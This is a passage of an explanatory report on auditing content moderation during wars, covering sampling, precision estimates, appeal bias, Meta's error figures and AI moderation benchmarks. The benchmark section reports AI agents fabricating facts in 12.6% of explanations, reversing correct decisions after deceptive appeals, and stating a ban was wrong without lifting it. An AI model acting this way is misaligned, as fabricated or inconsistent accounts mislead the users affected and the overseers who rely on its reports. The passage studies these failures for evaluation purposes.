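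To measure the effect of later evidence, Lu and Setiawan compared answers based only on pages published before a claim with answers based on everything in the dataset. Using the full dataset raised accuracy from 78.2% to 84.4%. They attribute about half the gain to strict hindsight and the rest to the larger number of documents. A second dataset showed almost no gain, but it contained few later pages.

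Using events from after the model's training reduces the first leak. The second leak is harder to prevent afterwards, because search engines' date filters still let later pages through. Lu and Setiawan found a reliable publication date for only about 40% of the evidence in the first dataset. A platform that wants to replay a crisis next year should therefore save the relevant pages while the crisis is happening.

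### What to record during the crisis

A replay can't reproduce everything about a new war, so the platform also needs a random sample of decisions from the war itself. Software can pick posts at random from those it removed, demoted, labelled or left alone, and save each one with its score, the threshold and the evidence available at the time. This takes almost no staff time, and reviewers can judge most of the sample later, when they have more time and better facts. Posts that made the news or won an appeal are useful for finding faults, but they don't show how common the faults are.

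Staff can track review delays from the first hour, but an average that covers only finished reviews can mislead them. Suppose reviewers decide 60 of 100 flagged Farsi posts within ten minutes, and the other 40 are still waiting after five hours. The average delay for finished reviews is below ten minutes. Staff would learn more from a report that reviewers had decided 60% of the posts after 15 minutes and still only 60% after five hours.

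The platform should also count harmful views, which are views of violating posts before it acted on them. It needs to estimate the views that authentic posts lost to removal or demotion too. Otherwise, a platform that removed every post at upload would appear perfect because it recorded no harmful views.

None of this shows what would have happened if the platform had chosen a different measure. In the earlier dam example, leaving the video alone and demoting it had the same expected harm when the video was about 21% likely to be false. For posts close to such a point, a platform could choose between the two measures at random and compare the results afterwards. By its own estimates, the experiment would add almost no expected harm, but people living below the dam might reasonably object to it. The experiment is easier to justify for posts about distant events.

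### A worked audit

Suppose that in the first week of a war, software removes 10,000 posts and leaves 1,000,000 up. Two months later, staff check random samples of both groups.

| | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Posts in the sample | 500 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions in the sample | 60 | 4 |
| Estimated wrong decisions overall | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| 95% range | about 900 to 1,500 | about 550 to 5,100 |

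Since 60 of the 500 sampled removals were wrong, precision is 88%. The estimate of missed posts is much less certain because it depends on only four posts. Any total from 550 to 5,100 is reasonably compatible with that result. A sample this size would contain four or more missed posts only about 2.5% of the time if the total were 550, and four or fewer about 2.5% of the time if it were 5,100.

The two estimates imply that 10,800 posts broke the rules and that the software caught 8,800 of them, or 81%. Because the number of missed posts is uncertain, the true share could be anywhere from about 63% to 94%. A manager who saw only the 81% figure might think the system had improved or worsened since the last crisis when the difference was due to chance.

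Staff could find more missed posts by concentrating on those that scored just below the threshold. But a new kind of violation may get low scores, so they still need to sample the low-scoring posts. Even if they checked 500 of these and found nothing, up to about 0.6% could be violations, or 6,000 in a million.

The audit also counts a missed post with 700,000 views the same as one with 50. Sampling views instead of posts corrects this and gives an estimate of prevalence.

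### Unresolved cases and unlucky decisions

Some sampled posts will still be unresolved after two months, like the video of the strike on Evin Prison. Suppose 40 of the 500 sampled removals are unresolved, in addition to the 60 that were wrong. The precision of 88% counts all 40 as correct. If they were all wrong, precision would be 80%. Leaving them out gives 87%, but that assumes the unresolved posts resemble the others. They probably don't, because footage is hardest to verify when it comes from places with few witnesses and no internet. It is better to publish the range of 80% to 88% with the number of unresolved posts, and to check those posts again after six months.

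Staff need to judge a decision separately from its result, because the facts may later show that a reasonable decision was wrong. Demoting the dam video was the best choice when it had a 30% chance of being false. If the dam had burst, the demotion hid a true warning, but a platform that changed its rule because of this one case might do worse next time.

| | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
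| **Reasonable on the evidence** | Keep the procedure | Correct the post and ask whether better evidence was within reach |
| **Unreasonable on the evidence** | Fix the procedure despite the good result | Correct the post and fix the procedure |

People who know how a crisis turned out struggle to judge which earlier decisions were reasonable. A platform can get a fairer judgment by showing the evidence saved at the time to reviewers who don't know the outcome. It can also check many decisions together. If it demoted 100 videos that each had an estimated 30% chance of being false, about 30 should prove false. If only 10 did, the estimates were too high, even if each decision looked sensible at the time.

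An audit should also record cases where staff correctly applied a rule that events had made outdated, such as when Meta kept removing hostage videos that families were sharing.

### Biases in the results

Many platforms publish the number of posts they restored after appeals, but this number is a poor substitute for a random audit. Suppose that users appeal 30% of the 1,200 false removals and win 40% of those appeals. The platform restores 144 posts, or 1.4% of its removals, although 12% of its removals were wrong. YouTube's reinstatements in 2020 understated its false removals for the same reason.

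Accuracy measured by appeals also improves when the appeals process gets worse at catching mistakes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users whose accounts Meta's AI deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. If the second system repeats the first one's mistake, the appeal fails and the company records the deletion as correct. Appeals reveal even less about harmful posts that moderation missed, since the people those posts endanger may never see them.

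Auditors may also copy the software's verdict. If they can see that it removed a post for incitement, they may read incitement into the post. If this led them to accept half of the 60 wrong removals in the sample, they would report a precision of 94% instead of 88%. Hiding the verdict from auditors and mixing removed posts with surviving ones would largely prevent this.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one language. Suppose 400 of the 500 sampled removals are in English, with 28 mistakes, and 100 are in Arabic, with 32. The error rate is 7% in English and 32% in Arabic, but 12% overall. For a language with 1% of removals, the sample would contain about five posts, too few to estimate an error rate. Staff can take a separate sample of several hundred removals from each language in the crisis, then weight the results by each language's share of removals to get the overall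 rate.

### Checking calibration when conditions change

When an attack throws off a classifier's calibration, and the only change is in how common violations are, staff can correct the scores using odds:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

Suppose half of the graphic videos in the training data broke a rule, but only a fifth of those in the crisis do. The base odds of a violation fall from 1:1 to 1:4, so the correction divides each video's odds by 4. A score of 0.8, or odds of 4:1, becomes odds of 1:1, or a probability of 50%.

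The correction assumes that harmless posts still look the way they used to. After a bombing they often don't, so reviewers need to label a sample of new posts. If they check 100 random posts that scored about 0.8 and find that 50 break the rule, the true share is probably between 40% and 60%. That is enough to show on the first day that the scores are too high, and that a threshold meant to remove only posts with at least an 80% probability of a violation has to rise.

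Checking accuracy early works for a rule on graphic violence, where reviewers can usually decide from the post itself. It works less well for scores that estimate authenticity, because fakes are often settled sooner than genuine videos. Reviewers can quickly expose an old clip once someone finds the original, but they may take days to confirm that a new video is genuine. An early check that uses only settled cases will therefore contain too many fakes and make a detector's flags look more reliable than they are.

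### Meta's published error rates

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of it. It also put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong.

These figures are compatible. In the worked audit, too, 12% of removals were wrong, but false removals made up only 0.12% of all posts. The smaller figure is low mostly because Meta removes so few posts. If users uploaded enough extra holiday photographs to double the total number of posts, and Meta removed none of them, the figure would halve. It is a poor measure of the risk to someone filming a war, whose posts are much more likely than holiday photographs to reach a threshold.

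The Post Millennial, an American news site, reported that Meta counted over 36.5 million false removals on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, which together come to more than half a million a day.

The number of false removals also falls when a platform removes less, as Social Media Today pointed out. Precision is harder to improve by removing less, and Meta's has probably risen. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one to two in ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. By mid-2026, fewer than one in ten were mistakes on both platforms, and precision on Instagram was about 92%. But neither precision nor the 0.1% figure counts missed posts.

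Meta estimates precision from random samples of its enforcement actions, according to its *Precision* (2025). The measure covers most of these actions. Two people may label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. This catches careless mistakes, but not mistakes that all three make because none of them knows a particular fact about a distant war.

Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company estimates the number of false removals. It calculates precision separately for each policy, because spam accounts for hundreds of millions of actions a quarter and violence and incitement for fewer than 10 million. This is sound, but when a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader category. Posts about a new war in a less common language are likely to provide few samples, so their estimated error rate could be based largely on ordinary posts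 from elsewhere.

Short failures also barely change quarterly figures. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false removals for what the company called a very brief period. If false removals doubled for three days in a quarter when 10% of removals were otherwise wrong, precision for the quarter would fall only from 90% to about 89.7%. A similar failure in the first three days of a war would be just as hard to see.

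Prevalence, the usual measure of what a platform misses, depends on how the company detects and labels posts as well as on events. Meta attributed a rise in the prevalence of violent and graphic content in the third quarter of 2025 largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Facebook's figure then fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, and Meta credited its detection technology. The figure later rose to 0.20–0.21%, about where it had been three quarters earlier, and Meta attributed this rise to real-world events.

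In March 2026, Meta said its next reports would reflect the use of AI to help measure prevalence. This may allow much larger samples. But if the measuring system misses the same kinds of posts as the moderating system, those posts will not appear in the figures.

### Meta's comparison of AI with human reviewers

Meta claims that its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. If human reviewers had made the 10,000 removals in the worked audit, then by those figures AI would have made 1,044 false removals instead of 1,200 and 9,680 correct ones instead of 8,800. Precision would rise from 88% to about 90% and missed posts would fall from 2,000 to 1,120, both worthwhile improvements.

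The statement that Harrison Dupré quotes gives only averages, with no sample size and no breakdown by language or type of event. A difference of 13% is hard to detect in a small sample. If human reviewers are wrong in 12% of removals and AI in 10.4%, a test needs about 6,400 removals from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta can easily collect that many for spam, but perhaps not for posts in one dialect about a war that began a week ago.

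The result also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Before deploying a model, Meta compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If their decisions are the standard, a model is marked correct for repeating an expert's error and wrong for avoiding it. In the Southport case, Meta's experts cleared two images that the Oversight Board later said Meta should have removed, and a model that also cleared them would have been marked correct. The models also learned partly from reviewers' decisions in past appeals, according to heise online, which adds to the problem.

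A better comparison for a crisis would give AI and human reviewers the same random posts and the same fixed set of evidence, without letting either see the other's answers. Once the facts had settled, a separate group who had not seen either set of answers before could judge both. The results should list false removals, missed posts and "unknown" answers separately, because admitting uncertainty is different from guessing wrong.

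### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

An AI agent can open other pages and check a user's history before it decides about a post. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this. Its benchmark, MIRAGE, has 750 tasks: 300 on disputed Wikipedia edits, 300 on refunds and fraud in an online shop, and 150 on moderating a copy of Reddit. The page the agent sees first often points to the wrong decision, and the evidence that settles the case is on another page. For instance, a harmless-looking post may belong to a coordinated campaign that is visible only in several users' histories.

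The researchers ran eight models on a sample of 115 tasks. They measured how many of the necessary pages an agent visited, how well its stated reasoning fitted the facts, and whether its decision was right, with partial credit for acceptable alternatives. The table shows the results for four of the models on the Reddit tasks.

| Model | Necessary pages visited | Reasoning score | Decision score |
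|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 61.6% | 30.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.7% | 28.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.1% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.5% | 18.7% | 44.0% |

The agents often reached the right decision without finding or understanding the evidence for it, so a test that scored only decisions would have made them look much more dependable than they were. On Wikipedia tasks involving coordinated editing, where first impressions are especially misleading, the average decision score was 10.2%. Across all 2,424 runs, 12.6% of the agents' explanations contained fabricated facts.

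Telling agents what to check raised their decision scores by an average of 7.9 points on Reddit and 11.4 in the shop. It did not raise them on Wikipedia, even though the agents visited slightly more of the right pages there. More searching therefore only partly solves the problem.

Sakib and colleagues also tested appeals on some of the Reddit and shop tasks. After a deceptive appeal, the GPT model reversed 60% of its correct decisions and the Gemini model 52%. When appeals gave sound evidence against wrong decisions, neither model fully corrected any of them, and the best of the four models tested corrected 11.1%. Some agents wrote that the decision was wrong but did not lift the ban. If Meta lets similar systems read the explanations and files that EU users will soon be able to attach, users who lie convincingly could win appeals more often than users who tell the truth.

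Newer models than those tested in MIRAGE may investigate better. The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes a crisis hard. It uses only text, limits agents to 25 steps and draws its cases from English-language platforms in Western countries. Above all, every task contains the evidence needed to settle it, but in the first hour after an explosion such evidence may not exist anywhere.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested how four models apply written rules on four moderation datasets. Strong overall scores hid substantial failures on individual criteria. The models struggled most when the decision depended on one aspect of a post rather than on how harmful it seemed in general. Decisions about war footage often depend on one such aspect. The video of Armenian prisoners broke Meta's rule because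 it showed their faces, and a less violent video could have broken it for the same reason.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses real posts from the social network Bluesky, including their images, to compare models that receive the platform's written policy with models that learn from its earlier decisions. It scores both against the decisions of Bluesky's own moderators, so it measures agreement with them and can't reveal their mistakes. In a new kind of crisis, there may also be no earlier decisions to learn from.

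LiveFact is the only one of these benchmarks that changes the evidence over time, and it measures that time in days. None of them measures how many people see a post while the system is deciding, or how much harm each mistake does. A platform therefore can't choose a model for a crisis from their scores alone, but in its own replays it could score investigation, reasoning and decisions separately, as MIRAGE does.

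### What the Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish

In its Haifa decision, the Oversight Board asked Meta to invest in stronger tools for detecting AI-generated media and to publish data on how they perform. The Board wants the figures broken down by language, by country and by whether the crisis protocol was active, for comparable periods before and after Meta introduces the tools. The periods need to be comparable because a tool introduced just as a war ends will appear to have reduced the number of fakes.

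After Meta announced its move to AI moderation in March 2026, the Board's four co-chairs made broader requests in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They asked the company to publish results from its tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) that show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also called for regular audits of actual performance and for independent oversight.

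Meta already publishes some regional data because the law requires it. The Board had recommended that Meta report restrictions on accounts and pages by region and country. Meta committed to only part of the recommendation. In its update for the second half of 2025, it marked the work complete and pointed to its transparency reports under the Digital Services Act. Those reports cover the EU, so they can't show how Meta treated users in Gaza or Iran. Ofcom's post-crisis analysis could contain similar information about Britain, but platforms don't have to publish it.

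Companies have good reason to keep moderation thresholds secret while they are in use, because detailed figures could help people evade their systems. That risk is a much weaker reason to withhold an audit two months later that lists, for each language, the number of posts sampled, the wrong and unresolved decisions, and the typical delay. The published ranges would be wide for small languages, which would show where a company needs to check more posts before it relies on its software in another crisis.
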